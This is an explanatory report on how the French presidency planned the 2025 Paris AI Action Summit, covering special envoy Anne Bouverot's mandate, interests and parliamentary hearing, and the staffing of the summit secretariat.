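# How the Élysée planned the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit, and the role of its special envoy

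## How did France come to host the third AI summit, and why did the Élysée run it?

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) that France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. French president Emmanuel Macron and Indian prime minister Narendra Modi co-chaired it. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, including several dozen heads of state, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The summit was the third in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in May 2024.

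The Élysée, the French president's office, ran the preparations. Macron put a special envoy in charge, Anne Bouverot, an engineer and business executive with a doctorate in AI. Ministries contributed people and expertise, but no minister led the project. The hosts of the two earlier summits had given their science ministries a larger role.

### The summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul

In June 2023, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, promised to hold a summit on the dangers of the most advanced AI systems, which British officials called "frontier AI". It took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, with a guest list limited to about 100 people. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to a declaration that such systems could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology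 prepared the summit with two representatives of the prime minister, whose appointment the UK government announced in August 2023 in *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations*. They were Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, who had been Britain's "sherpa" (the official who negotiates for a leader before a summit) at the G7 and G20. Both worked inside the department, and its minister, Michelle Donelan, launched the formal talks with other countries, as the government announced at the time.

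The Seoul summit, which the British and Korean governments organised jointly on 21 and 22 May 2024, was smaller. Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol co-chaired a leaders' session by video on the first day, and Donelan and the Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, hosted ministers in person on the second. Sunak's government again paired the department with the prime minister's office for the British side of the preparations. The UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024) names its choices as Imran Shafi, the department's director of AI policy, and Henry de Zoete, Sunak's own AI adviser. A leader had therefore already used a personal representative to prepare a summit before Macron chose one.

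### France's offer to host

The British named the next two hosts on the opening day at Bletchley. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) announced that Korea would co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months and that France would host the next in-person summit a year after Bletchley. A Korean government spokesperson said that the science minister was delighted to co-host. A spokesperson for the French presidency welcomed the work on the risks of frontier models and said that France would be happy to be the next host. No French minister appears in the announcement, so the commitment was the president's from the day it was made public.

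It is less clear who proposed that France host. Bouverot said in a July 2024 interview on the Washington AI Network's podcast (2024) that France had "volunteered". Clifford gave a slightly different account on 8 November 2023, in evidence for the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). When a member of parliament asked whether the Korean and French meetings would be about safety or about AI more widely, he replied that this was for the hosts to decide, but that the British had pitched the summit to them, and they had accepted it, as the AI safety summit. Both accounts can be true, since a government can volunteer to host a summit that another government is offering.

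Macron or his staff must have agreed to host the summit before the Bletchley meeting ended, because France's acceptance was already public while that meeting was going on. Bouverot has placed the decision slightly later. She told the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee on 5 February 2025 that the president had decided to organise the summit more than a year earlier, following the one at Bletchley (*Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). In the podcast, she also spoke as though France had volunteered partly because of a report on AI policy that she had co-chaired. That report came out four months after the offer, so it cannot have prompted it, though it may explain why Macron chose her.

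### President, prime minister and envoy

France's 1958 constitution divides executive power between the president and the prime minister. The president, whom voters elect directly, negotiates and ratifies treaties under Article 52 and accredits ambassadors and envoys to foreign powers under Article 14. The prime minister directs the government, which conducts the nation's policy and has the civil service at its disposal under Article 20. Presidents since Charles de Gaulle have interpreted their powers broadly and treated foreign affairs as their own responsibility. The French call this the *domaine réservé*, or reserved domain, a phrase that does not appear in the constitution.

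A summit of heads of state falls easily on the president's side of that line, but the Élysée is an office of advisers with no large administration to stage one. A meeting for a thousand guests needs contracts, accountants and security staff, and most of those staff work for ministries. A special envoy gets round the difficulty by speaking for the president to foreign governments and companies while the ministries provide staff and other resources. For example, the Ministère de l’économie's order, *Arrêté du 18 juillet 2024* (2024), placed a budget adviser part-time with the summit's secretariat.

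The natural French comparison is COP21, the United Nations climate conference that France hosted near Paris in late 2015. As with the AI summit, the government set up a temporary secretariat and relied on a prominent figure from outside the usual diplomatic career, the economist Laurence Tubiana, to do the preparatory work with other countries. But Tubiana was the special representative of the foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, who presided over the conference. President François Hollande lobbied other leaders and opened the proceedings. The envoy for the AI summit instead represented President Macron directly. Macron also had his own special envoy, the diplomat Olivier Poivre d'Arvor, for the United Nations ocean conference in Nice in June 2025.

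The AI summits also lacked the permanent secretariat, rules of procedure and shared negotiating text of a United Nations climate conference. Whoever ran the Paris meeting could choose its themes, guests and format, so control of the preparations mattered more than it had in 2015.

### From the AI Commission to Seoul

When France agreed to host the summit, its prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, already had a group of experts working on national AI policy, the AI Commission, co-chaired by Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion. Bouverot told the Washington AI Network that the commission's task was to update a 2018 report by the mathematician Cédric Villani, because generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text and images) had since changed the field. The case for action was largely economic. In the hearing at the Assemblée nationale, one deputy cited Aghion's estimate that AI could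 add €250 billion to €420 billion to French output in 2034.

The commission submitted its report on 13 March 2024, with 25 recommendations for making France a major player in AI, according to Sorbonne University's *Report proposed by the government's AI commission* (2024). Borne had left office in January, and Macron received the report. The French executive typically handles subjects the president cares about in this way, with a prime minister commissioning the study and the president receiving it and deciding how to respond politically.

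Sixteen days later, on 29 March, Macron chose Bouverot to organise the summit. The handbook on AI by AFNU (2025), the French association for the United Nations, also dates the appointment to March 2024 and credits it to the president. The Élysée had thus agreed to host the summit and picked its organiser more than seven weeks before the Seoul summit opened, although the working groups for Paris only started that summer.

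The two strands came together on 21 May 2024, when Macron gathered technology executives, researchers, politicians and European commissioners at the Élysée the day before VivaTech, a large technology fair in Paris. Davies (2024) reported for Euronews, in *Macron announces new investments in tech*, that Macron called the contest over AI an "existential battle" for France and Europe, on which their ability to create wealth would depend. He named talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance as its five fronts. The announcements that followed were mostly domestic and included €400 million for AI research and training at nine university sites, a target of training 40,000 to 100,000 people a year, and €10 million for public debates in cafés around the country.

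On the same day, and in the same building, Macron joined the leaders' session of the Seoul summit by video. Bouverot also spoke at the Élysée gathering. The caption to a photograph of her speaking there, in Axios' *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert* (2024), still describes her as co-president of the AI committee, nearly eight weeks after she became envoy. The mix-up is understandable, since national AI policy and the international summit shared a host, a room and several people.

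The Seoul summit also set some of the business for Paris, though Bouverot was free to decide much of the programme. Under the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which closed the Seoul meeting on 22 May, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop proposals on when an AI system's risks become severe, for discussion before the French summit. The day before, sixteen AI companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the French summit if they had not already done so. The next edition of an international scientific report on AI safety was also due in time for Paris.

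### How a summit for 2024 became one for February 2025

In November 2023, the French summit was expected in late 2024. The British announcement put it a year away. Clifford told the House of Commons committee that it would take place in "roughly a year", but that nobody had confirmed the dates. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* placed it in the autumn after the Korean meeting.

By April 2024 the British wording had loosened to a summit in France "over the next 12 months", which could run into spring 2025. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, a report on what delegates had agreed there, then referred to "next year's" meeting in France. The economy ministry's order of 18 July has 2025 in its title, and on 19 July Bouverot told the Washington AI Network that the heads of state would meet on 11 February. So the move into 2025 was probably known around the time of Seoul, and the date was firm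 by mid-July.

Neither Bouverot nor the ministry gave a reason for the timing on those occasions, so what follows is inference. Paris was busy with the Olympic and Paralympic Games from late July to early September 2024, and the Grand Palais, where the summit took place, was one of the Olympic venues. Bouverot later wrote in the official press kit that the eyes of the world would be on Paris again "six months after the 2024 Olympic Games", but she was drawing a comparison, not explaining the date. A summit on the anniversary of Bletchley would also have fallen only days before the American presidential election and less than six months after Seoul. France's own political upheaval is a less likely reason, because Macron dissolved the lower house of parliament on 9 June 2024, after the talk of "next year" at Seoul.

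Whatever the motive, the delay from November to February meant that Donald Trump's administration would represent the United States, three weeks after his inauguration. In November, it would have been Joe Biden's outgoing administration, which had backed the Bletchley process. Axios' *France stakes its place as an AI hub* (2024) described the Paris meeting as probably the first test of whether the new administration would engage with other countries on AI at all.

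### The case for presidential control

French officials explained at length why they wanted the summit, but said much less about why the presidency, and not a ministry, should run it. Bouverot came closest in her account to the deputies, but she said only that the president had decided. The reasons for his control have to be inferred from what he and his officials said about AI, diplomacy and money.

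Macron's own record on AI is the most solid of them. He took office in May 2017, and the first national AI strategy followed within a year. The Cour des comptes (2025), the national audit court, counts three phases since then. The first, from 2018 to 2022, mainly strengthened research. The second, which the government announced in late 2021 and put into practice mostly from 2023, aimed to spread AI through the economy. Macron announced the third at the Paris summit. According to the French government's *FRANCE 2030* (2024), he had called AI a strategic priority on the day of the Élysée gathering in May 2024, with nearly €2.5 billion from France 2030, the state's investment plan. Macron had used his own speeches to launch AI policy for seven years, so he was unlikely to hand its largest international event to a minister.

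The second theme was France's diplomatic standing. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists among the country's strengths a "fully mobilized diplomatic apparatus" and its place among the seven countries that take part in all the landmark international AI initiatives. Julien Nocetti, an adviser on the ministry's policy planning staff, told the deputies that more than 300 initiatives on AI governance already existed and that France hoped to break the deadlock with a model of its own, as others had done for the oceans and the internet. He said he was speaking for himself and not for the ministry, while Bouverot, beside him, spoke as the president's envoy and so could answer for the summit in parliament.

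The third theme was investment. Bouverot told the same hearing that the summit had a clear economic aim, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI, and that France would respond to the United States and China by relying on talent and on open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. In January 2025 Macron told the country's ambassadors that the summit would mainly be about innovation, talent and the position of France and Europe, according to Northeast Live's *PM Modi to Attend AI Action Summit in France on February 10-11* (2025). An Élysée background note of 7 February 2025, which IEU Monitoring (2025) reposted, presents the summit as an occasion to make Europe an ideal place to train talent, build infrastructure and invest in AI. Macron already had a model in Choose France, a yearly gathering at Versailles where foreign companies meet the government and French start-ups. In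 July 2024 Bouverot said that other European countries were asking whether the summit could do something similar for them.

These aims differ a good deal from those of November 2023, when the presidency's spokesperson spoke only of analysing, understanding and responding to the risks of frontier models. A year later, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Action Summit* (2024), a note to its European partners, France began its rationale with the opportunities for economic growth, social development, innovation, and better access to health, food, energy and education. By then the organisers had also replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's name. France therefore did not give the economic case as its reason when it offered to host. Macron may have had that case in mind all along, or it may have grown with the AI Commission's report. It is unclear from the public statements which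 is true.

Outside observers suggested several motives. Pouget (2024), in *France’s AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, argued for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, that France had given the risks of frontier AI lower priority to promote its own vision of openness and innovation. Neuillé (2025), in *From Safety to Action*, wrote days before the opening that Macron hoped to use the event to promote French leadership in Europe and beyond. Laura Caroli of CSIS judged afterwards that Macron had clearly used the summit to present France as Europe's leader in AI and as a star host. She also thought the very large guest list had made agreement harder but helped to attract investors. France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments at the time.

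Much of this needs little inference, since Bouverot had said publicly that the purpose was to put France on the map. That aim explains why the government wanted the summit, but not why the Élysée ran it, since a minister could also have promoted France. A more mundane explanation for the Élysée's control is that an invitation to other countries' leaders carries most weight when it comes from a leader of the same rank, which in France is the president.

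Running the summit from the Élysée had the unplanned advantage of continuity. France had four prime ministers (Borne, Gabriel Attal, Michel Barnier and François Bayrou) between accepting the summit in November 2023 and opening it in February 2025. A summit under the prime minister's office would have changed hands three times. Macron remained president throughout, and Bouverot kept her post.

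## What was Anne Bouverot asked to do, and with what authority?

Macron asked Bouverot to organise the summit. The rest of her mandate is less clear, because neither the Élysée nor the government appears to have published a decree appointing her or a letter of mission, the document in which a French president or minister often sets out an appointee's task and deadline. The best evidence is the Élysée's announcement of 29 March 2024 and her own statements and actions over the following ten months.

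### The wording of the task

The announcement referred to continuing international initiatives on AI and to "open and democratic" governance. Neither phrase constrained Bouverot much. The initiatives could be the safety work that began at Bletchley Park, or the much wider work on AI at the United Nations and other international bodies. "Open" could refer to who takes part in decisions about AI, or to open-source software, which France was already promoting.

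Even the summit's name was unsettled. It was called a "safety" summit in March and still on 18 July, in the Ministère de l'économie's order on the secretariat's budget adviser. The next day, in Washington, Bouverot called it the AI Action Summit and explained the change to an American audience.

Her title varied as well. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025), the record of her parliamentary hearing, calls her the president's special envoy "for the organisation of this summit". The host of the Washington AI Network podcast introduced her as France's special envoy for AI, which would be a much bigger job. The narrower title better fits her work up to February 2025. The wider one may have begun as a host's shorthand, though the Tokyo Forum's *Anne Bouverot*, a speaker profile for 2026, still uses it.

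### An unpaid post attached to the president

French law does not define the post of presidential special envoy. The constitution gives the president the power to accredit envoys, but they normally represent France in a particular country, whereas Bouverot's job was to bring other countries to Paris. The World Economic Forum's *Anne Bouverot* and the Paris Peace Forum's *Anne Bouverot*, both conference biographies from the period, place her in the president's office. She did not report to a minister or have a ministry under her.

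The secretariat is better documented. The order on its budget adviser has an official reference number and cites the decrees that govern senior civil servants and the state's financial controllers. In French administration, such acts show who may do what in the state's name. Officials normally need a published delegation to sign decisions for a minister. Bouverot does not seem to have had one, so she probably could not sign contracts or spend public money herself, whatever influence she had over those who could.

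The post was also unpaid. One of Macron's aides phoned Bouverot one evening in early 2024 to offer it to her, while she was finishing the AI Commission's report, and she accepted after some thought. The Élysée had therefore chosen her before the commission reported, more than two weeks before the public announcement.

### Why Macron might have chosen her

Bouverot studied at the École normale supérieure (ENS), one of France's most selective institutions, and completed a doctorate there in 1991. Some of her biographies say the doctorate was in computer science, others in artificial intelligence. She did not expect AI to affect society any time soon, so she went into telecommunications. She joked about that forecast in December 2024, when she returned to the Washington AI Network's podcast for an interview at Station F, a large start-up campus in Paris. White House Correspondents Insider covered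 the interview in *Anne Bouverot Interview “Global Ecosystem of AI Coming Together”* (2024).

Bouverot spent about twenty years at the French telecoms group Orange. She was chief of staff to the head of its British business from 2004, and from 2007 she worked on international expansion, with assignments in Kenya, Armenia, Tunisia and Portugal. In 2011 she became head of the GSMA, the global association of mobile operators, which promotes common technical standards and runs the Mobile World Congress, a large annual trade fair in Barcelona.

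Of all her jobs, heading the GSMA looks most similar to her work on the summit. The GSMA's members compete with one another, and its head has to get them to agree on standards without the power to order them to. She also had to deal with governments and help stage a very large event. Bouverot has described the role as being as much about diplomacy as telecommunications.

In August 2015 she moved to Morpho, a French company with about 8,600 staff in 55 countries that sold biometric identification, including facial recognition, to governments and businesses. She ran it until it was sold to the investment firm Advent International in 2017. Around then she co-founded the Abeona foundation, which funds work on the social effects of AI. She has chaired the ENS board since July 2022.

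This gave her an unusual mix of technical training, experience of selling to governments, and contacts among researchers. Her public biographies list no post in an embassy or a ministry, so she depended on the foreign ministry for diplomatic experience. Macron may have thought this a reasonable trade-off for a meeting that would include company heads and researchers as well as heads of state.

He also knew roughly what she thought about AI. Pouget noted in July 2024 that she had also led the AI Commission, whose report largely dismissed the dangers of frontier AI as hype. The report gave more weight to the risk of a few companies controlling the technology, and to the effects on jobs, languages and cultures. Aghion and the other members also contributed to the report, so it is not simply her opinion. Still, the Élysée had no reason to expect her to organise another summit centred on the dangers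 of frontier AI, as Bletchley had been.

### Her outside interests

An unpaid envoy has to earn a living somewhere else, and Bouverot had several business roles when she took the post or shortly before. The main ones were these:

| Organisation | Her role | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Cellnex, a Spanish operator of mobile phone masts | Non-executive chair | March 2023 (board member from 2018) |
| TowerBrook Capital Partners, a private equity firm | Senior adviser | 2018 |
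| Ledger, a French maker of devices for storing cryptocurrency | Independent board member | 2019 |
| Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company, which protects the independence of Reuters news | Board member | January 2021 |
| Technicolor Creative Studios, a visual effects company | Chair | 2019 |

It is not clear how long she kept all of these roles. The Org's *Anne Bouverot*, a business profile from her time as envoy, lists the Thomson Reuters position as current and Technicolor as a past job. It includes Cellnex, TowerBrook and Ledger among the roles in which she "has also served", so she may or may not have left them by then. Biographies from the World Economic Forum and the Paris Peace Forum say she was at the time advising "a number of public and private technology companies", as well as fast-growing start-ups, but neither names the companies. The two biographies use almost the same wording,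 so they probably have a common source.

That gap matters more than the roles in the table. None of the five organisations is known mainly for developing AI models. An unnamed technology company might well have been known for that, or might have wanted a place at an event to which Bouverot was inviting executives and investors.

A 2013 law on transparency in public life requires anyone with a public-service mission to prevent conflicts of interest, including situations that only appear to influence their judgement. It also requires the president's staff to declare their interests and assets to an independent authority, the Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique. It is uncertain whether an unpaid special envoy counts as staff for this purpose. The authority publishes the interests of ministers and members of parliament but not those of presidential staff, so the public would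 not have seen a declaration from Bouverot even if she filed one.

Her non-profit roles overlapped with the summit more visibly. According to the Fondation de l'ENS's *AI Summit*, the ENS, whose board she chaired, was selected to host the events on AI and society. She also co-chaired the steering committee of the AI & Society Institute with the physicist Marc Mézard, as Fondation Abeona (2023) announced when the institute opened. The institute then became one of five organisers of the summit's public consultation. Both choices are easy to defend on merit, since the ENS is an obvious place to hold a discussion of AI in Paris and the institute worked on this subject. However, the organisers did not explain who made the choices, which makes them harder to judge.

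### What she could decide, and what she could not

The organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes Bouverot's role modestly, as "coordinating the work of contact groups", a task she shared with the five thematic envoys. It makes the secretariat responsible for organising the meeting and its communication, and the foreign ministry responsible for coordinating other ministries. A steering committee of countries, institutions and outside experts provided general direction.

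Bouverot nevertheless seems to have had considerable influence over the programme and the guest list. She told the Washington AI Network that wherever she went she invited chief executives, investors and civil society leaders to the summit. She also offered to partner with outside events that might raise interest in it, and asked the host to suggest women working in AI whom she did not yet know, because she wanted the photographs from Paris to be more balanced than usual. She could also answer questions about details of the programme. At her hearing in February 2025, Michel Guiniot, a deputy from the far-right Rassemblement National, asked whether the word "efficient" in the title of a round table echoed Elon Musk's new role in the Trump administration. Bouverot replied that the organisers had chosen the titles well over a fortnight earlier, and not for political reasons. It is not public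 how much of the programme she decided alone and how much she decided with Macron's advisers.

Bouverot had less influence where money or state authority was involved. In November 2024, for example, France launched a set of challenges called "Convergence IA" to showcase work by universities and companies. The French government's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024) lists three people as launching it together, in this order: Clara Chappaz, the junior minister for AI; Bouverot; and Bruno Bonnell, who ran France 2030. Bonnell's office organised the challenges. Bouverot could attach the summit's name to such a programme, but others provided the staff and funds.

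Bouverot could not make anyone contribute to the largest project she promoted, a foundation for AI in the public interest. She could only design the scheme and ask for money. Under her plan, partner governments would provide half of it, and companies and philanthropists a quarter each.

Foreign governments also limited what she could do in more ordinary ways. In mid-December 2024 she met a South Korean official at the French foreign ministry. He wanted his country to take part, but parliament had just impeached President Yoon after he declared martial law. Nobody knew who would represent Korea or whether officials could come at all, and a French envoy could not settle either question.

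The summit's declaration depended most on governments. *The 15 days that upended Macron's vision for European AI*, an article from the eve of the summit that survives on Kritik Bakış, reports that China and the United States were still arguing over the wording and that French officials were lowering expectations of a deal. It quotes an aide to Macron, who said the text would show a collective effort even if some countries did not sign. Bouverot could prepare a declaration and argue for it, but other governments would decide whether to sign it, and Macron's staff were managing expectations alongside her.

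Some tasks went to Macron or his ministers from the start. Macron invited other leaders to dinner at the Élysée on 10 February. The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, took charge of the 9 February meeting of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body that had to agree on its plan for the year.

Bouverot answered to Macron, who had appointed her and could presumably end her mission at any time. Deputies could question her but not remove her. After the summit, the foreign affairs committee that had heard Bouverot questioned Chappaz, by then a minister attached to the economy ministry. According to the Assemblée nationale's record of that session, Chappaz called the summit an immense success and a moment of collective pride. A minister thus defended to parliament an event that the president's envoy had organised, as one would expect in a system where the government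 answers to parliament and the president does not.

### Washington, New York and Germany in July 2024

Bouverot was already travelling under her mandate in July 2024. She was in Germany in the second week of the month. On 18 July she met representatives of countries including Nigeria, South Korea, the Netherlands and India at the United Nations. By 19 July she was in Washington for talks with the US government, and she recorded her interview with the Washington AI Network the same day.

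Bouverot called this the consultative phase. She said she was collecting ideas and examples that the summit could recommend, and that France was not going to tell the world what to do about AI. One example had already come from Germany, which has a long tradition of high-level talks with trade unions about changes at work. She thought AI would change about 80 percent of jobs and eliminate or create smaller numbers, and that employers could not manage this against the unions.

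Bouverot said her "top goal" was to focus on deliverables. She argued that the Bletchley and Seoul summits had done well at bringing people together and getting companies to make voluntary commitments, but that at some point governments had to stop adding more commitments and do something concrete. The network published the interview six days later as *Anne Bouverot, President Macron’s Special Envoy for AI, calls for action* (2024), and Axios put her call for "concrete action" in a headline the next day.

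The main deliverable was to be what Bouverot called public interest AI. Many countries in Africa, Latin America, South-East Asia and parts of Europe lacked the companies and laboratories to develop AI themselves, and she wanted to help them get computing power, data and practical training. She said this was the message she heard most clearly wherever she went.

On safety, she wanted to review the promises companies had already made, without asking for new ones. The host, Tammy Haddad, said a voluntary commitment basically means nobody is checking. Bouverot accepted that such promises were a normal way to start. She wanted to move towards technical standards and have companies publish how well they met them. She also thought most test results should be public, with an exception for national security. This would partly answer Haddad's objection, since outsiders could see which companies were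 falling short. But publication does not force a company to improve, and Bouverot proposed no penalty for those that didn't.

She also explained why the title no longer included "safety". She thought the word drew attention to risks and kept people from being "on the front foot", while "action" showed that governments were not meeting just for the sake of it. She wanted to talk about detecting cancer, changing education and dealing with climate change, because red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and frontier models meant little to most citizens.

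She was also talking to an administration that might not last, and she acknowledged that nobody knew how the November election would turn out.

### The hearing of 5 February 2025

Bouverot appeared before the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee five days before the summit opened, too late for deputies to change much. She also had to share the two-hour session with Nocetti, from the foreign ministry, and Benoît Tabaka, Google's head of public policy in France.

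The committee's chair, Bruno Fuchs, began by asking about the future of the summit series and about the foundation, which he said would have €2.5 billion over five years. Bouverot said the foundation would support databases and open-source tools, but she did not confirm the sum or say whether the summits would continue. She also announced a coalition for sustainable AI, which would look at the technology's effects on the environment and on work. She later said the coalition would set up an observatory to measure the impact of data centres, individual queries and industrial uses.

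The deputies' questions soon spread well beyond the summit, to the Chinese company DeepSeek, dockers in Le Havre, nuclear engineers and child abuse images. Sabrina Sebaihi, a Green deputy, cited a UN report on racial discrimination through facial recognition. Only Nocetti replied, and briefly. Nobody mentioned that Bouverot had once run a company that sold facial recognition systems.

Sophia Chikirou, of the left-wing party La France insoumise, asked Bouverot what had become of the AI Commission's 25 recommendations, which Chikirou said needed €5 billion over five years, now that the government was cutting the budget for public research. When Bouverot did not answer, Chikirou asked again and added, "Do you feel heard?" Bouverot said that the government had already taken up some of the recommendations and that she hoped it would carry out others at the summit or afterwards. Her answer was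 thin, but deputies were treating her as if she were responsible for national AI policy, when her job was only to organise the summit.

Her answer about the summit itself was also vague. Céline Calvez, from Macron's party, asked what concrete conclusion she hoped for. Bouverot said the purpose was vast and hard to reduce to one point, and that the essential thing was to create momentum in each area, through either concrete action or greater consensus. In July she had put deliverables first, but by February she had two to announce and held everything else to a looser standard.

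### How the aims changed

Part of the March 2024 wording, on continuing international work and on open and democratic governance, remained. In February 2025 Bouverot told the deputies that the summit should clarify who led on which aspects of AI, and that the declaration should reflect a consensus on developing it inclusively. "Inclusive" had largely replaced "democratic". In her introduction to the AI Action Summit press kit, she used "democratic" to refer to the quality of public debate in an age of generative AI, rather than governance. When she talked about openness at the hearing, she mostly meant open-source software.

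The emphasis on public interest AI was in place by July and lasted, though it narrowed a little. In July Bouverot promised to help poorer countries with computing power as well as data and training. At the hearing she described the foundation in terms of data and software, and talked about computing power mainly in terms of getting more of it for France and Europe.

The environment became far more prominent. In July Bouverot mentioned energy use only in passing, along with AI's potential to help with climate change. By February the environment had its own coalition, and she was presenting the summit as the first international meeting to deal with AI and energy together. National advantage also became more prominent. In Washington she had praised French companies and research, but she did not describe putting France and Europe on the map as the goal until the hearing.

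Some of this reflects her audience. Bouverot talked about Africa and Latin America at the start of a world tour, and about French competitiveness when she addressed French deputies. At about the time of the hearing, she also wrote the introduction to the press kit for an international readership. It is mostly about inclusion and the public interest and contains no economic target. The two sets of aims were compatible, and she seems to have held both throughout.

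Safety is harder to explain that way, because it is missing from both of her February texts, the introduction and the hearing. Bouverot herself brought up neither the existing commitments nor the testing of advanced models, although the July plan to review those commitments remained in the programme under Guillaume Poupard, the thematic envoy for trust in AI. The agenda did not mention the risk of an AI system escaping human control. When a journalist asked her about it shortly before the summit, she said there was no current evidence of that risk.

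## Who staffed the summit secretariat, and who paid for it?

A temporary state body, the *secrétariat général* or summit secretariat, handled the practical side of the summit under the career diplomat Chloé Goupille. Far less information is available about it than about Bouverot. The government does not appear to have published its size, its founding date or which ministry housed it.

The earliest firm evidence of the secretariat is an order of 18 July 2024, in which the Ministère de l'économie assigned it a budget adviser. French orders begin by listing the texts they are based on, and none of the five listed in this one concerns the secretariat. A decree or order creating the secretariat may still exist, because the ministry needed legal grounds only for lending its official.

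The AI Action Summit press kit of February 2025 mentions a dedicated team that had been working for almost a year. That places its start around Bouverot's appointment at the end of March 2024, so the secretariat probably formed between April and mid-July of that year.

Most of the evidence suggests that the secretariat was based in the foreign ministry. Goupille came from there, and the summit published its news through the ministry's accounts on five social media platforms because it had none of its own. But the contact groups' membership lists were on the Élysée's website, and the press kit distinguishes the secretariat from the ministry's own contribution. A meeting for more than 1,000 guests would have needed dozens of staff by the end. Many of them could have been contractors, or officials on loan for a few weeks, so any estimate of the core team's size would be unreliable.

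### Where the envoy's work stopped

On paper, Bouverot and the thematic envoys worked on the summit's statements and launches, while the secretariat worked on the event itself. The programme consisted of a day of conferences, round tables and bilateral meetings at the Grand Palais on 10 February, followed by the leaders' plenary session there on 11 February. The secretariat also dealt with journalists. A French government press release from 10 February, about a competition run by another office, lists the secretariat as a press contact.

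COP21 had divided the work in much the same way, with a diplomat, Pierre-Henri Guignard, running the secretariat alongside Tubiana.

Bouverot had spent months inviting people, and by 5 February she was telling deputies that the Grand Palais could not hold everyone who wanted to come, according to the Assemblée nationale's record. The limited space made the guest list a political question as well as a practical one, because someone had to choose which companies, researchers and campaigners would be in the room with heads of state. It is not public whether Bouverot, Goupille or Macron's advisers had the final say.

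### Chloé Goupille

Goupille had already worked for Macron as his deputy adviser on Europe from 2020 to 2023, according to *Chloé Goupille*, a speaker profile from the French chamber of commerce in Great Britain (CCFGB). In that role she helped to organise France's presidency of the Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states meet, in the first half of 2022. This was probably her most relevant experience, since it involved a long series of meetings for foreign delegations, with the president watching closely and the ministries doing much of the work.

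Her earlier posts were at the embassies in London and Berlin, and from 2013 to 2015 she advised the minister for European affairs, mainly on climate change and energy. She also followed France's contribution to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, and later advised France's representative at the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Washington. None of these jobs was about AI, but Bouverot and the thematic envoys already knew that subject and needed someone who knew how to host foreign governments.

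French presidents take most of their foreign policy advisers from the diplomatic service. After a few years, the advisers usually return to the ministry or leave for an embassy, and they keep their contacts at both the Élysée and the ministry. Goupille's career fits this pattern. The Élysée could run the summit through someone its staff already knew, and she could call former colleagues at the foreign ministry when she needed something. The earlier contrast between a presidential summit and a ministerial one is therefore less sharp, because the president's foreign policy staff mostly belong to the ministry.

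Her profile does not show who chose her or when she was appointed. Macron's office may have picked her, but the ministry could just as well have put her name forward.

Copenhagen Democracy Summit's *Chloé Goupille* still lists her as secretary general for a conference in May 2025, three months after the Paris summit. The secretariat may still have been paying bills and following up on announcements, or this may just have been her most recent title. The text is otherwise the same as the chamber of commerce's, so it doesn't independently confirm her career history.

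### How the economy ministry lent an official

The secretariat had few staff of its own and borrowed its budget adviser, Vincent Divry, from the economy ministry. Divry belonged to the *administrateurs de l'État*, the main corps of senior French civil servants. An order of 20 June 2024 had placed him in the ministry's general economic and financial control service, which monitors the finances of public bodies. On 17 July the minister sent a note about the summit post. The next day the head of the service, V. Nativelle, signed the order assigning Divry to it on the minister's behalf, and he started on 22 July. Macron had accepted the government's resignation on 16 July, but a loan of staff is routine enough for a caretaker minister to approve.

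According to the order, Divry was in the control service by *détachement*, under which an official moves into a different post and draws its salary. He went to the secretariat by *mise à disposition*, under which an official formally keeps the existing post and salary while working for another body. The host normally has to reimburse the lender, but the state can waive this when both are state bodies. The order does not mention reimbursement. If there was none, the economy ministry paid for Divry's time, and that part of the summit's cost appears in the accounts as ordinary ministry salaries.

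Divry worked for the secretariat part-time as an adviser. The order does not give the share of his week or describe his duties, but his title suggests that he helped to plan and keep track of the budget. Nothing in the order let him approve or block a payment. The post was probably part-time because ministries' own finance departments handled most of the payments, and the secretariat needed someone who understood their rules more than it needed an accounts office. A small budget is a less likely explanation. July, nearly seven months before the opening, was a sensible time to start because the large contracts would have been under preparation.

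No other loan is documented this well. The secretariat must have had more staff than Goupille and a part-time adviser, but public accounts of the summit do not include their names or home ministries. The most visible other ministry official was Henri Verdier, a thematic envoy who was already France's ambassador for digital affairs. It is also unclear whether any company lent staff, which matters because an AI company with an employee in the secretariat could have learned about the programme and guest list early.

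### What the ministries supplied

As coordinator, the foreign ministry could not give other ministries orders, because the prime minister normally settles matters between French ministries. It could only make requests, but these were presumably hard to refuse because the summit was the president's own.

The role suited the ministry. The French government's *Rapport annuel de performances* for 2025, which accounts to parliament for the ministry's spending, describes a reform the ministry was carrying out after a speech by Macron at its headquarters in March 2023. One of the reform's four priorities was to coordinate expertise from across the government on global issues.

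The ministry also had some expertise of its own. Its directorate-general for globalisation has nearly 450 staff, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Les mémos de la DGM*, but AI is only one of more than twenty subjects they cover, along with health, biodiversity, sport and gastronomy. The economic diplomacy directorate also helped organise the summit. The French government's performance report lists this work alongside business forums as support for companies expanding abroad, so at least one part of the ministry treated the summit as trade promotion.

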